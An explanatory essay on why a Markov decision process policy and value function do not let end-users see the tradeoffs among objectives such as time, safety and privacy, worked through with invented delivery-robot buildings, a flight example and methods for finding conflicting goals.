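# Why inspecting a Markov decision process policy and its value function is not enough for end-users to understand it

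## What do a policy and a value function tell you?

A planner that solves a Markov decision process returns a policy, which gives an action for every situation, and a value function, which gives the expected total cost from every situation onward. End-users cannot understand the plan from these two outputs alone. They care about several things, such as time, safety and privacy, and neither output shows which of these conflicted or what the planner gave up on one to do better on another.

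### The model and its solution

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions with uncertain results. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a cost C(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the decision maker got there. Many authors maximise rewards instead of minimising costs. The two conventions are equivalent because a cost is a negative reward, and Grand-Clément (2026) remarks in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that his results hold under either.

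Modellers usually describe a state by variables instead of listing the states one by one, and every combination of values is a state. A robot that keeps track of which of 50 locations it is in, which of two speeds it has set and whether it has just bumped into something has 50 × 2 × 2 = 200 states. *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies* (Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2024) gives a smaller example, an aircraft on a grid described by two variables, its column and its row. The aircraft starts two cells below the airport. Each move takes one unit of time, and one time in five the wind carries the aircraft to the cell left of the one it was aiming for, unless it is already at the left edge.

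A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Rules can also use the whole history or choose actions at random, but this brings no advantage when there is a single cost function. What Grand-Clément calls the "fundamental theorem of MDPs" includes the result that there is always an optimal policy that uses only the current state and never randomises. He adds that randomised rules may be hard to explain to practitioners, for instance where the states are patients' health conditions and the actions are treatments.

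The value function V gives, for each state, the expected total cost from there onward under a given policy. Its close relative, the action value Q(s, a), is the expected total after taking action a now and following the policy from then on. For an optimal policy the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a

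The cost of a situation is the cost of the best next step plus the average cost of the situations it may lead to. Some models multiply that average by a discount factor γ below 1, so that later costs count for less.

We can use the equation to calculate expected times in the flight example. From the cell just left of the airport, a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the aircraft where it is, so the expected time is 1/0.8 = 1.25. From the cell directly below the airport, an upward move takes one unit of time and has a 0.2 probability of ending in the cell left of the airport, so the expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 1.25. The cell to the left of the one below the airport is at the edge, where the wind does not affect an upward move, so its value is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25. The value at the start is therefore 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 2.25 = 2.45, which matches the 49/20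 that Steinmetz and colleagues give for their optimal policy.

Larger problems have loops, so a planner can't compute their values by working backward from the goal in this way. Instead, it can start with any guess for V and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. With discounting, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the equation's only solution.

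### A delivery robot in Building 1

Building 1 is an invention for this text, a cut-down version of the indoor navigation problem in Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*. A robot has to deliver a package. At the start it chooses between a detour through public areas and a corridor that crosses a private one. The corridor's mouth is right beside the starting point, so getting there costs nothing. At the mouth the robot chooses between half speed and full speed, and at full speed it is more likely to hit something. That leaves three plans:

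| Plan | Minutes | Expected collisions | Private areas crossed | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 15 | 0.1 | 0 | 16 |
| Corridor at half speed | 14 | 0.1 | 1 | 18 |
| Corridor at full speed | 10 | 0.6 | 1 | 19 |

Minutes, collisions and private areas are three objectives, that is, three things on which the plan should do well. An ordinary MDP has room for one cost. The usual way out is to multiply each objective by a number, its weight, and add the results. In Building 1 the weights are 1 for a minute, 10 for a collision and 3 for a private area:

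C(s, a) = 1 × minutes + 10 × expected collisions + 3 × private areas

Under these weights, a collision counts as much as ten minutes' delay, and a private area as much as three. The detour therefore has a total penalty of 15 + 1 + 0 = 16, the slow corridor 14 + 1 + 3 = 18 and the fast corridor 10 + 6 + 3 = 19. Designers often fix such weights in advance and adjust them by trial and error, according to *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026).

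Once the designer has chosen weights, the planner solves an ordinary single-cost problem. Grand-Clément derives this from the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so adding up the objectives at every step gives the same result as adding them up at the end. The derivation requires all objectives to share the same transition probabilities, as they do in Building 1, where there is one robot and one set of corridors.

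The planner can now work backwards. At the mouth, half speed has a lower action value (18) than full speed (19), so the robot should go at half speed and the mouth's value is 18. At the start, the detour has a lower action value (16) than the corridor (18), so the robot should take the detour and the start's value is 16. The policy is "detour; if in the corridor, half speed", and the value function is 16 at the start and 18 at the mouth.

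Its second half is needed, even though a robot that follows the first half never enters the corridor, because a policy has to cover every state. Most standard algorithms return a policy that is optimal from whichever state the robot starts in. If somebody puts the robot down at the mouth of the corridor, it still has an action to take.

### Value vectors, conflict and compromise

Each row of the table, leaving out its last column, is a value vector: the expected totals of a policy listed separately for each objective. The detour's is (15, 0.1, 0). One way to compute such a vector is through expected visits, also called occupancy frequencies or the occupation measure, which record how often on average a policy takes each action in each state. Writing x(s, a) for the expected visits and cᵢ(s, a) for the immediate amount of objective i, one has

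Jᵢ = Σ x(s, a) · cᵢ(s, a), summed over all states and actions

The visit counts are the same for every objective, and only the immediate amounts change. In Building 1, the count is one for the detour and zero for everything else. In the flight example, the aircraft visits the starting cell once and, on average, the cell below the airport 0.8 times, the cell to the left of that one 0.2 times, and the cell beside the airport 0.45 times. Each visit takes one unit of time, so the expected total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 2.45, the value found before.

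Comparing policies by their vectors requires a definition of "better" that does not depend on weights. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All three plans in Building 1 are Pareto-optimal. The fast corridor takes the fewest minutes, and only the detour crosses no private area. The slow corridor takes one minute less than the detour and has 0.5 fewer expected collisions than the fast corridor. The choice among the three therefore depends on the weights. If all the weights are positive, the planner always picks a Pareto-optimal plan. Grand-Clément proves this by noting that if another policy were at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, its weighted total would also be better, and the planner would have picked it.

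Objectives conflict when no available policy is best on all of them. This is common enough that *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) treats it as the general case. In Building 1, the best figures are 10 minutes, 0.1 collisions and no private areas, but no row of the table contains all three. A compromise is what the chosen policy gives up on some objectives to do better on others. Compared with the fast corridor, the detour takes five minutes longer but has 0.5 fewer expected collisions and crosses one fewer private area. Compared with the slow corridor, it takes one minute longer to avoid the private area and has the same expected number of collisions.

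### What the two outputs are good for

The policy and the value function are still all one needs to run the robot. *Why?* (2021), a paper on visual explanations of learned behaviour, gives the standard recipe, which is to take the action with the best action value in each state. A robot that stores the action values can do this without consulting the transition probabilities or the weights again. If it stored only the state values, it would also need the model to look one step ahead. The recipe also works in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trial and error, because the agent usually estimates one of the two value functions as it learns. The value function is therefore generally available alongside a trained agent's policy, as *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes.

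The value function also gives a reader a forecast of the total cost, here 16, and the action values show how close each decision was. The detour was better than the corridor by two units, and half speed was better than full speed by one. These are units of weighted cost, so a reader who does not know the weights will have trouble interpreting a difference of two.

A checker who has the model can also verify that the plan is optimal, without trusting the planner or knowing how it found its answer. The test comes from the fundamental theorem. For every state and action, the checker adds the immediate cost to the average value of the next state. If the smallest total in each state equals the stated value, and the policy's action attains it, the policy is optimal. Otherwise, the policy or the stated values are wrong. For Building 1, this means comparing 18 with 19 at the mouth and 16 with 18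 at the start. Grand-Clément states the theorem for discounted problems, but the same test works here because every delivery ends after at most two choices, so working backwards justifies it.

### Two people, two questions

A successful check shows that the plan is optimal in the model. Whether that is useful depends on the person's role. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), a survey of explainable planning, distinguishes three roles: the end-user, who works with the system or has a stake in its plans; the domain designer, who builds the model; and the algorithm designer, who develops the planning method. The survey describes formal certificates that a planning problem has no solution as useful to designers for debugging but not meant for end-users. The optimality check for an MDP seems to belong in the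 same category.

The designer wants to know whether the model is correct. Suppose the robot's bumper is better than the designer assumed, and full speed in the corridor leads to 0.2 expected collisions instead of 0.6. The fast corridor then has a cost of 10 + 2 + 3 = 15, which is lower than the detour's. The checker would not have detected the error, because it used the same wrong figure as the planner. To find the mistake, the designer has to measure something in the building.

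An end-user, by contrast, wants to know whether the plan is right for them. Suppose the recipient waiting for the package would count a private area as half a minute's inconvenience rather than three. For that person, the detour has a cost of 16, the slow corridor 15.5 and the fast corridor 16.5, so the robot should have gone through the corridor at half speed. The table's figures are accurate and the planner made no error, but this person would still choose a different plan.

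The designer can measure a collision rate, because it is a fact about the robot and the corridor, but no measurement of the building will show how many minutes avoiding a private area is worth. A person whose office is on the corridor may well say ten. If the recipient gives a different number, one set of weights cannot match both of these end-users. The recipient has found another modelling mistake only in the formal sense that the weights are part of the model.

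Researchers mostly agree that the usual outputs, a policy and its value function, serve end-users badly. Steinmetz and colleagues write that end-users typically cannot understand such policies easily, and that planners do not justify choosing one policy over the others. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018), in *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, worry that people who do not understand why a system behaves as it does cannot judge how far to rely on it. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, describe communicating a policy as an open problem and list multiple objectives among the things that make it harder.

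For their 2020 robot study, Sukkerd and colleagues turned the end-user's question into a task with a right answer. The user must decide whether the proposed plan is the best available one given their own priorities, or whether another available plan would suit them better. The impatient recipient in Building 1 should conclude that another plan would be better, but to work this out they need the value vectors of both the detour and the slow corridor, and the planner returned neither.

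## What meaning is lost when everything the user cares about becomes one number?

Suppose the recipient in Building 1 asks what the delivery will be like and gets the value at the start, 16. With weights of 1 per minute, 10 per expected collision and 3 per private area, that is the total for the detour, which takes 15 minutes with 0.1 expected collisions and no private area. A 10-minute trip with 0.3 expected collisions and one private area would also total 16 (10 + 3 + 3). Building 1 has no such route, but the recipient can't tell that from the number.

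Knowing the weights helps only a little. The recipient then has one equation with three unknowns:

minutes + 10 × expected collisions + 3 × private areas = 16

None of the amounts can be negative, so the trip takes at most 16 minutes and the expected number of collisions is at most 1.6. Anyone who knows the building can also see from the policy that the detour avoids the private area, which narrows the possibilities further. But a 16-minute trip with no collision and a 6-minute trip with a guaranteed collision would still give the same total.

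*Strategy Masking* (2025) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning, that users cannot see what each factor contributes when a designer models rewards and long-term values as single numbers. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has destroyed a vase and whose owner asks why it did not swerve. With a single learned value function, the only available answer is that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate objectives, the answer could be that swerving would have almost eliminated the risk to the vase but raised the probability of running into the family dog by 0.5%. Unlike the single number, this answer lets the owner tell whether they disagree with the robot's predictions, because they think it overestimated the risk to the dog, or with its weights, because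 they accept the estimate but think the vase was worth the risk.

Some designers convert the amounts to utilities before adding them, which makes the total even harder to relate to anything a user could observe. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) presents a robot whose utility is a weighted sum of utilities for travel time (0.8), safety (0.1) and intrusiveness (0.1). Suppose each of these runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. A total of 0.8 could then come from a plan with the best possible time and the worst possible safety and intrusiveness, or from one that scores 0.75 on time and 1 on both of the others. To recover the travel time in minutes, a reader would have to undo the addition and then the conversion.

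The value function also adds up rewards and penalties over time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits action values by time step to show when an agent collects its rewards, which the total does not reveal. Without discounting, a breakdown in the robot's first minute adds the same penalty as one at the recipient's door, although the later breakdown may leave no time to send another robot.

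### Units and distant chances

Building 1 is easy to interpret because a minute has weight 1, so a reader who knows the weights can treat 16 as equivalent to 16 minutes' delay. But Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) observe in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* that utility usually expresses a preference among states, not a tangible quantity such as money or time. One of their models recommends pairs of elective courses to computer science students over three terms, with rewards for completing degree requirements. If one pair has a value two units higher than another, a student can conclude that the model ranks it higher, but the two units don't correspond to anything in the student's life.

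Khan and colleagues also point out that people have no good intuition for the probability of an event several steps ahead. The flight example from the previous section shows this with only two moves. The wind diverts the aircraft one time in five, and the aircraft avoids the cell beside the airport only if the wind diverts neither of its first two moves, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The chance that it ever ends up in that cell is therefore 0.36, though a user might guess 0.2, the chance of a diversion on a single move.

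The value function combines all such chances with the rewards. To see how, start from its definition as an expected sum. Write r(s) for the reward in state s under the policy's action, and s₀ for the starting state:

V(s₀) = Σ γᵗ · P(state at time t is s) · r(s), summed over all times t and states s

The reward r(s) does not depend on the time, so we can first add up everything that multiplies it. This sum, over all times t, is the expected number of visits to s, discounted if γ is below 1:

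x(s) = Σ γᵗ · P(state at time t is s)

V(s₀) = Σ x(s) · r(s), summed over all states s

This is the formula that gave the value vectors in the previous section, applied to a single reward. One can find the visits without listing every time step, because each visit to a state is either the start of the trip or an arrival from somewhere else:

x(s′) = (1 if s′ is the start, otherwise 0) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · x(s)

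Here π(s) is the action the policy gives in state s. Let x be the expected number of visits to the cell beside the airport. The cell below it gets 0.2 visits, and each leads to the cell beside the airport. The cell below the airport gets 0.8 visits, and each leads there with probability 0.2, which adds 0.16. The wind also holds the aircraft in the cell with probability 0.2, which adds 0.2x. So x = 0.2 + 0.16 + 0.2x, which gives x = 0.45, as in the previous section.

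Each term of the identity multiplies how often something happens by how much it matters. The first factor is a prediction and the second is at least partly a judgement, and neither can be recovered from the product alone. Collisions contribute 1 to the detour's total of 16 because the robot expects 0.1 of them at a weight of 10. A nuisance that is certain to happen, with a weight of 1, would contribute the same, as would a one-in-a-thousand disaster with a weight of 1,000, though most people would want to know which of these they were facing.

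Showing the user the whole sum instead of its result would be impractical, because the sum has one term for every state and the course-advising model has 117.4 million states. Khan and colleagues group states with the same reward, which leaves at most four terms in that model, and build their explanations from the visit counts.

Even visit counts are easy to misread when the model discounts. In a second model, which prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, one explanation for caregivers is that the recommended action is likely to lead to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". That is nearly two-thirds of the total, because the discount factor is 0.95 and the discounted visits to all states add up to only about 19.9. A caregiver who knew only that the model looks 100 steps ahead could take it for about an eighth. The counts make sense if one imagines that the process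 has a 5% chance of stopping at every step, but Khan and colleagues concede that a user may need the discounting explained.

### Different values for the same policy

The values also depend on choices that don't affect what the robot does. If the designer of Building 1 multiplies every cost by 10, the detour has a total of 160 and the slow corridor 180. The robot still takes the detour, but the difference between the totals grows from 2 to 20. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that multiplying all rewards or costs by the same positive number never affects which policies are optimal, whatever the transition probabilities.

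Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious freedom, called potential-based shaping. The designer picks any number Φ(s) for each state, the state's potential, and changes the rewards to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With costs the signs flip, so that C′ = C + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′). In a problem without discounting, the potential of the final state has to be 0. Suppose the designer of Building 1 gives the start a potential of 4 and the mouth of the corridor a potential of −8:

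| Action | Original cost | Shaped cost |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: take the detour | 16 | 16 + 4 − 0 = 20 |
| At the start: go to the mouth | 0 | 0 + 4 + 8 = 12 |
| At the mouth: half speed | 18 | 18 − 8 − 0 = 10 |
| At the mouth: full speed | 19 | 19 − 8 − 0 = 11 |

At the mouth, half speed still has a better action value than full speed (10 versus 11). At the start, the detour now has an action value of 20 and the corridor 12 + 10 = 22, so the robot still takes the detour. But the value function has changed from 16 to 20 at the start and from 18 to 10 at the mouth. A reader would conclude from the original values that the mouth is slightly worse than the start, but from the shaped values that it is much better.

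The policy survives because the potentials cancel along any route. The adjustment for leaving a state cancels the one for arriving there, except at the start, where every route begins. The total reward for both the detour and the slow corridor therefore falls by exactly 4. The designer could even choose potentials that make every optimal value zero, as Klassen (2016) points out in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the 1999 paper. In Building 1, potentials of −16 and −18 would make the value function 0 at both the start and the mouth and leave the policy unchanged.

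Designers use shaping to help an agent learn faster by rewarding progress, but careless bonuses can teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Using differences of potentials as bonuses prevents this, because the agent loses any bonus for approaching the goal when it moves away again. Ng and colleagues showed that this and positive rescaling are the only safe ways to change the rewards if the designer knows nothing more about the problem. So a user who inspects a trained agent may well see shaped values.

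Comparisons between actions in the same state are more robust. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that shaping shifts a state's value and all its action values by the same amount, so the differences between them do not change. In Building 1, the detour leads by 2 and half speed leads by 1, both before and after shaping. Rescaling would change these figures but not their ratio, so a user can rely on the fact that the first decision was twice as clear-cut as the second.

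An expert who also has the transition probabilities can calculate every action's expected immediate reward from the action values, as Skalse and colleagues prove. The expert subtracts the average value of the next state from the action value. For the move to the mouth, this gives 18 − 18 = 0 in the original model and 22 − 10 = 12 in the shaped one. The result is the cost that the designer entered, but it is still one number. The expert cannot split the detour's 16 into minutes and collisions, or tell from the 12 that the designer used shaping.

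*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) examines how this freedom can make a reward function harder to read. In one of its grid worlds, the reward is 1 on a goal square and 0 everywhere else, which is easy to understand from a picture. Adding shaping based on the distance to the goal made the picture much harder to understand. To reverse this, a program searches through the potentials for an equivalent reward function that is as simple as possible, for instance one with few nonzero rewards. In the grid worlds, it recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on rewards learned from preference comparisons, which remained noisy. Jenner and Gleave judged all this from the plots and did not test readers, but the difference is clear in the hand-designed examples. However, a simpler reward function would not help the recipient in Building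 1 much, since it would still mix time with collisions.

### Scales without a unit

Minutes and collisions have a meaning before the designer adds them up, but intrusiveness has no unit, so the designer has to invent a scale. Suppose Building 1 also had semi-private rooms, and the designer set a penalty of 0 for a public area, 1 for a semi-private one and 3 for a private one. A route through four semi-private rooms would score 4 and a route through one private area 3, so the private route would count as less intrusive. With a penalty of 5 for a private area, it would count as more intrusive. No measurement can decide between 3 and 5. By contrast, switching from minutes to seconds multiplies every route's time by 60 and doesn't change their order.

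Sukkerd and colleagues treat scales such as intrusiveness separately from event counts and standard measurements. They accept that a planner can use carefully defined penalties for these scales, but they object to showing users the total, because an expected sum of such penalties "does not have a well-defined meaning". If the penalty is 3 for crossing a private area and 1 for a semi-private room, a total of 1.5 could mean a 50% chance of crossing a private area or an average of 1.5 semi-private rooms crossed. They propose giving the expected number of events at each level instead, for example that the robot will be non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

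A user can picture these counts and check them by walking the route. If the designer changes the penalties but the plan stays the same, the counts stay the same too. They do not settle whether four mild intrusions are worse than one severe one, but the user may have a view on that. The designer still decides which category each room belongs in, and someone whose semi-private room is a sickroom may disagree. The problem arises within a single objective, so separating intrusiveness from time and safety would not remove it.

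### Money as the unit

A careful designer could reply that the units are badly chosen and that using money would fix the problem. Suppose the weights in Building 1 are prices in dollars, so that the detour costs $16. This would be a real improvement, because the recipient can compare a difference of $2 with what they would pay for a better delivery. The designer also couldn't multiply every weight by 10 without quoting false prices. If the designer undertakes to report the actual expected cost, shaping is ruled out too, because it would raise the detour to $20 when nothing in the building had become more expensive.

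Even if the total were in dollars, adding the costs together would still hide what they were for. A $16 trip could take 15 minutes with 0.1 expected collisions, or 10 minutes with 0.3 and a private area on the route, and a dollar's worth of collisions could be a rare accident or a frequent scrape. The user study by Sukkerd and colleagues expressed preferences in money, and each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel time. But participants also received the plan's estimated time, collisions and intrusiveness as separate figures, and had to work out the total cost from them. They could not have done this from a total calculated at somebody else's prices.

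The experimenters also assigned the prices for the participants. Outside an experiment, somebody has to decide what an intrusion costs. Hayes and colleagues object that this usually falls to engineers, who guess the preferences of the people entitled to decide. They add that many people may find it unacceptable to combine ethical concerns with economic ones. A repair bill gives some basis for pricing a collision, but an office worker who thinks the robot has no business in the private area may refuse to name a price for letting it in. No single person pays the $18 for the slow corridor. The recipient waits the 14 minutes, the robot's owner pays for any repairs, and the people in the private area put up with the intrusion.

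## Why can neither of them show which objectives conflict?

Objectives conflict when no plan is best on all of them, so whether they conflict depends on every plan the robot could follow. The policy describes only one of these plans. The action values compare it with others, but only by the weighted total of the objectives, and the same totals can arise whether or not the objectives conflict.

A second invented building shows this. In Building 2 the choices and the weights are the same as in Building 1. The corridor is slower, but it runs through public areas only. The value vectors give minutes, expected collisions and private areas crossed:

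| Plan | Building 1 | Building 2 | Weighted total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | (15, 0.1, 0) | (15, 0.1, 0) | 16 |
| Corridor at half speed | (14, 0.1, 1) | (17, 0.1, 0) | 18 |
| Corridor at full speed | (10, 0.6, 1) | (16, 0.3, 0) | 19 |

In both buildings, half speed is better at the mouth of the corridor (18 against 19) and the detour is better at the start (16 against 18). All four action values are the same in both buildings, so the planner returns the same policy and value function.

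Yet in Building 2 nobody has a reason to prefer the corridor. The detour is the fastest plan, no other plan has fewer expected collisions, and no plan crosses a private area. In Building 1, the robot could arrive five minutes earlier by going through the corridor at full speed, so a recipient in a hurry could object to the detour.

A method for detecting conflicts from the policy, the values, the action values and the weights would have the same input in both buildings, so it would give the same answer, which would be wrong in one of them. Skalse and colleagues apply the same test to data about reward functions. The data are enough to answer a question only if any two reward functions that produce the same data also have the same answer. Adding the detour's value vector to the input would not help, because it is (15, 0.1, 0) in both buildings. The recipient can learn from it what the delivery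 will be like, but not whether a faster one was possible.

We can see where the information disappears by subtracting the detour from the slow corridor, one objective at a time:

Building 1: 1 × (−1) + 10 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 2

Building 2: 1 × 2 + 10 × 0 + 3 × 0 = 2

A conflict between two plans appears as terms with opposite signs. In Building 1 the corridor saves a minute and adds a private area, while in Building 2 it only adds two minutes. The action values contain the sum of the terms, and a user cannot tell from the sum whether any of them was negative.

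### Conflicts depend on the alternatives

*On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives* (Purshouse and Fleming, 2003) defines two objectives as conflicting if a change to the solution improves one and worsens the other, and as in harmony if the change improves both. Both relations can hold between the same two objectives in one problem, so time and safety need not always conflict, although people often talk as if they do by nature.

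In Building 2, for example, switching from half speed to full speed in the corridor saves a minute but adds 0.2 expected collisions, so time and safety conflict. Switching from the corridor at full speed to the detour saves a minute and also avoids 0.2 expected collisions, so here the two objectives are in harmony. The conflict inside the corridor doesn't matter for a robot at the start, because the detour is at least as good as both corridor plans on every objective. The conflict becomes relevant if the robot is put down at the mouth of the corridor and has to go on from there, because the two remaining plans are then (17, 0.1, 0) and (16, 0.3, 0), and neither is best on both time and safety.

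A general warning that "faster routes can be less safe" would do little to help someone judge a particular delivery. Sukkerd and colleagues write that end-users must be able to recognise whether a situation involves a tradeoff, and they list this ahead of understanding which tradeoff the planner made. From their explanations, the user therefore learns either that the plan has the best possible value on every objective or that the objectives conflict in this particular problem.

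### A weight that leaves no trace

So far we have assumed that the user knows the weights. A user who doesn't know them can learn even less from the outputs, because a weight can change a great deal without affecting what the user sees.

Suppose the designer of Building 1 doubles the weight of a private area from 3 to 6. The slow corridor's total is now 14 + 1 + 6 = 21 and the fast one's is 10 + 6 + 6 = 22. The detour crosses no private area, so its total is still 16, which is still the lowest, and the policy and the value at the start don't change. With any weight w, the slow corridor's total is 15 + w and the fast one's is 16 + w, so every w above 1 leads to the same policy and the same value of 16. A recipient who looks at the policy and the value can't tell whether the designer considered a private area as bad as two minutes' delay or as bad as two hours'.

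The value at the corridor's mouth does rise from 18 to 21. But it would rise just as much if the corridor took three minutes longer at either speed, so a reader who notices the change can't attribute it to privacy. Few readers would think to look up the value of a place the robot never goes, either.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited observations of an optimal agent leave a wide range of possible rewards for states it could reach but doesn't visit. The range is limited, because a high enough reward would make the agent go there. In Building 1, the limit is a private-area weight of 1. The recipient from the first section, who would count a private area as half a minute, can conclude from the policy that the designer's weight was at least 1, but an office worker who would count it as ten minutes can't tell whether the designer's weight was higher or lower than theirs.

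Action values can even hide whether the designer penalised collisions at all. Suppose a robot going through the corridor at full speed has a 60% chance of one collision and no chance of more. The designer could assign a cost of 13 to a run without a collision and 23 to a run with one, which averages 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 23 = 19. The designer could also assign 19 to both, which would give the same action value without penalising collisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for someone who knows the action values and the transition probabilities, the only remaining uncertainty about the combined costs is how they are distributed across each action's possible outcomes.

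### What the full model contains

The planner's outputs don't show which objectives conflict, but someone with the full model could work it out. If the model gives the transition probabilities and the separate amounts of time, collisions and privacy for each action, one can calculate the value vector of every plan and compare the vectors. For Building 1, this takes a table with three rows.

If the designer adds up the objectives by hand and enters only the total, the model no longer contains the separate amounts a user would need. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore require the designer to record the features behind each objective, such as a path's length, the density of obstacles on it and the kind of area it leads to, along with a formula that converts them into minutes or collisions.

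Listing every plan also quickly becomes impractical. A robot with the 200 states from the first section and four actions in each would have 4²⁰⁰ policies, a number with 121 digits. Finding the conflicts in such a problem requires a method that doesn't go through the policies one by one.

### Goals that no plan can achieve together

*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to explain which goals conflict in problems without uncertainty where the planner cannot achieve every goal. In its running example, three packages have to go to three different places, and the only truck with any fuel has 13 units. The truck can deliver any two of the packages but not all three. The three goals are therefore a minimal unsolvable set, which means no plan achieves all of them but dropping any one makes the rest achievable. If a user asks why the plan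 doesn't deliver the first package, the answer is that doing so would mean leaving out one of the other two. With 16 units of fuel, the same three goals no longer conflict.

Earlier methods answered such questions by computing one plan that delivers the first package and comparing it with the original. Eifler and colleagues object that the two plans may also differ in ways unrelated to the question. They instead give an answer that holds for every plan that delivers the package.

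A problem can have several minimal unsolvable sets, which together show which goals conflict. In one example, a rover should collect a soil sample, collect a rock sample and take a high-resolution image. One minimal set contains the soil sample and the image, and the other contains the rock sample and the image. So the rover can collect both samples, but it can't take the image if it collects either one. A user who asks why the rover doesn't take the image learns that it would then have to give up both samples.

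Users can also ask about how a plan achieves its goals. In a version of the package example with more fuel, a user might want the trucks to avoid a road with heavy traffic. One answer is that a single truck could then no longer deliver all the packages. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues added faster algorithms and a richer range of properties in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*.

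None of these answers explains why the goals conflict. Eifler, Hoffmann and Frank look for the smallest change to the constraints that would remove a conflict, such as extending a deadline by an hour. In the package example, three more units of fuel would be enough. Knowing this could be more useful to someone who can buy fuel than a list of packages to leave behind.

### Adding probabilities

A plan without uncertainty either avoids a storm or doesn't, but an MDP policy may avoid it on some flights and not on others. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore ask users to state properties with thresholds. Each property sets either a minimum probability, such as a 70% chance of avoiding the storm, or a maximum expected total, such as an expected travel time of 5.

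Their flight example, which the first section used for travel times only, also includes a thunderstorm and an area of heavy traffic. The direct route avoids the traffic but goes through the storm. Because of the wind, no policy that reaches the airport can be sure of avoiding the storm. Two of the slower policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Probability of avoiding the storm | Probability of avoiding the traffic |
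|---|---|---|
| Best at avoiding the storm | about 0.78 | 0.168 |
| Compromise | 0.752 | 0.36 |

A policy can be 19 percentage points more likely to avoid the traffic if it is about 3 points less likely to avoid the storm, which many passengers would consider a good trade. Beyond that point, the trade becomes much worse. A policy that avoids the traffic with a probability above 0.36 has no chance of avoiding the storm.

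Travel time also conflicts with avoiding the storm. No policy with an expected time of 3 or less has any chance of avoiding it, and with a limit of 5 the chance is at most 0.752. The fastest policy takes 2.45 on average, so it always flies through the storm, but a passenger would have no reason to suspect this from the number 2.45. Allowing a time of 8 would not resolve the conflict between the storm and the traffic, because the ceiling of 0.36 applies however long the flight takes.

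We can use the same method to distinguish our two buildings. Suppose the recipient asks for a delivery that takes at most 14 minutes, has at most 0.2 expected collisions and avoids the private area. In Building 1, the slow corridor meets the time and collision limits, and the detour meets the collision limit and avoids the private area. No plan takes 14 minutes or less without crossing the private area, so the time limit and the privacy requirement form a minimal unsolvable set. In Building 2, the time limit is an unsolvable set by itself, because no plan is that fast. The recipient could therefore get a faster delivery in Building 1 at the expense of somebody's privacy, but giving up other requirements wouldn't get them one in Building 2.

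### Searching for the minimal sets

With n properties there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, but a program can skip testing most of them. If some policy satisfies a set of requirements, it also satisfies any set with fewer or looser ones. If no policy satisfies a set, none will satisfy it with added or tighter requirements. The algorithm of Steinmetz and colleagues keeps one list of sets it has found solvable and another of sets it has found unsolvable. It repeatedly picks a set whose solvability can't be inferred from either list, tests it and adds it to the matching list. When no such set remains, it returns the minimal sets in the unsolvable list.

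For the recipient's three requirements in Building 1, three tests are enough:

1. At most 14 minutes and no private area: unsolvable. Adding the collision limit would not change this, so there is no need to test all three requirements together.
2. At most 14 minutes and at most 0.2 collisions: the slow corridor satisfies both. Each of these requirements is therefore also solvable by itself.
3. At most 0.2 collisions and no private area: the detour satisfies both, so avoiding the private area is solvable by itself too.

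If the program had begun with all three requirements together, it would have needed a fourth test. In their implementation, Steinmetz and colleagues order the tests so that every unsolvable set the program finds is already minimal. A user can therefore stop the search early and still have a correct, though incomplete, list of conflicts.

Each test is an optimisation problem in its own right. Its unknowns are the expected visits x(s, a) from the first section. A limit βᵢ on the expected total of objective i becomes a single linear condition:

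Σ x(s, a) · cᵢ(s, a) ≤ βᵢ, summed over all states and actions

Further conditions make the visits consistent with the transition probabilities and ensure that every trip ends at a goal. Yes-or-no variables allow only one action in each state. If no values of x(s, a) meet all the conditions, no policy has all the properties.

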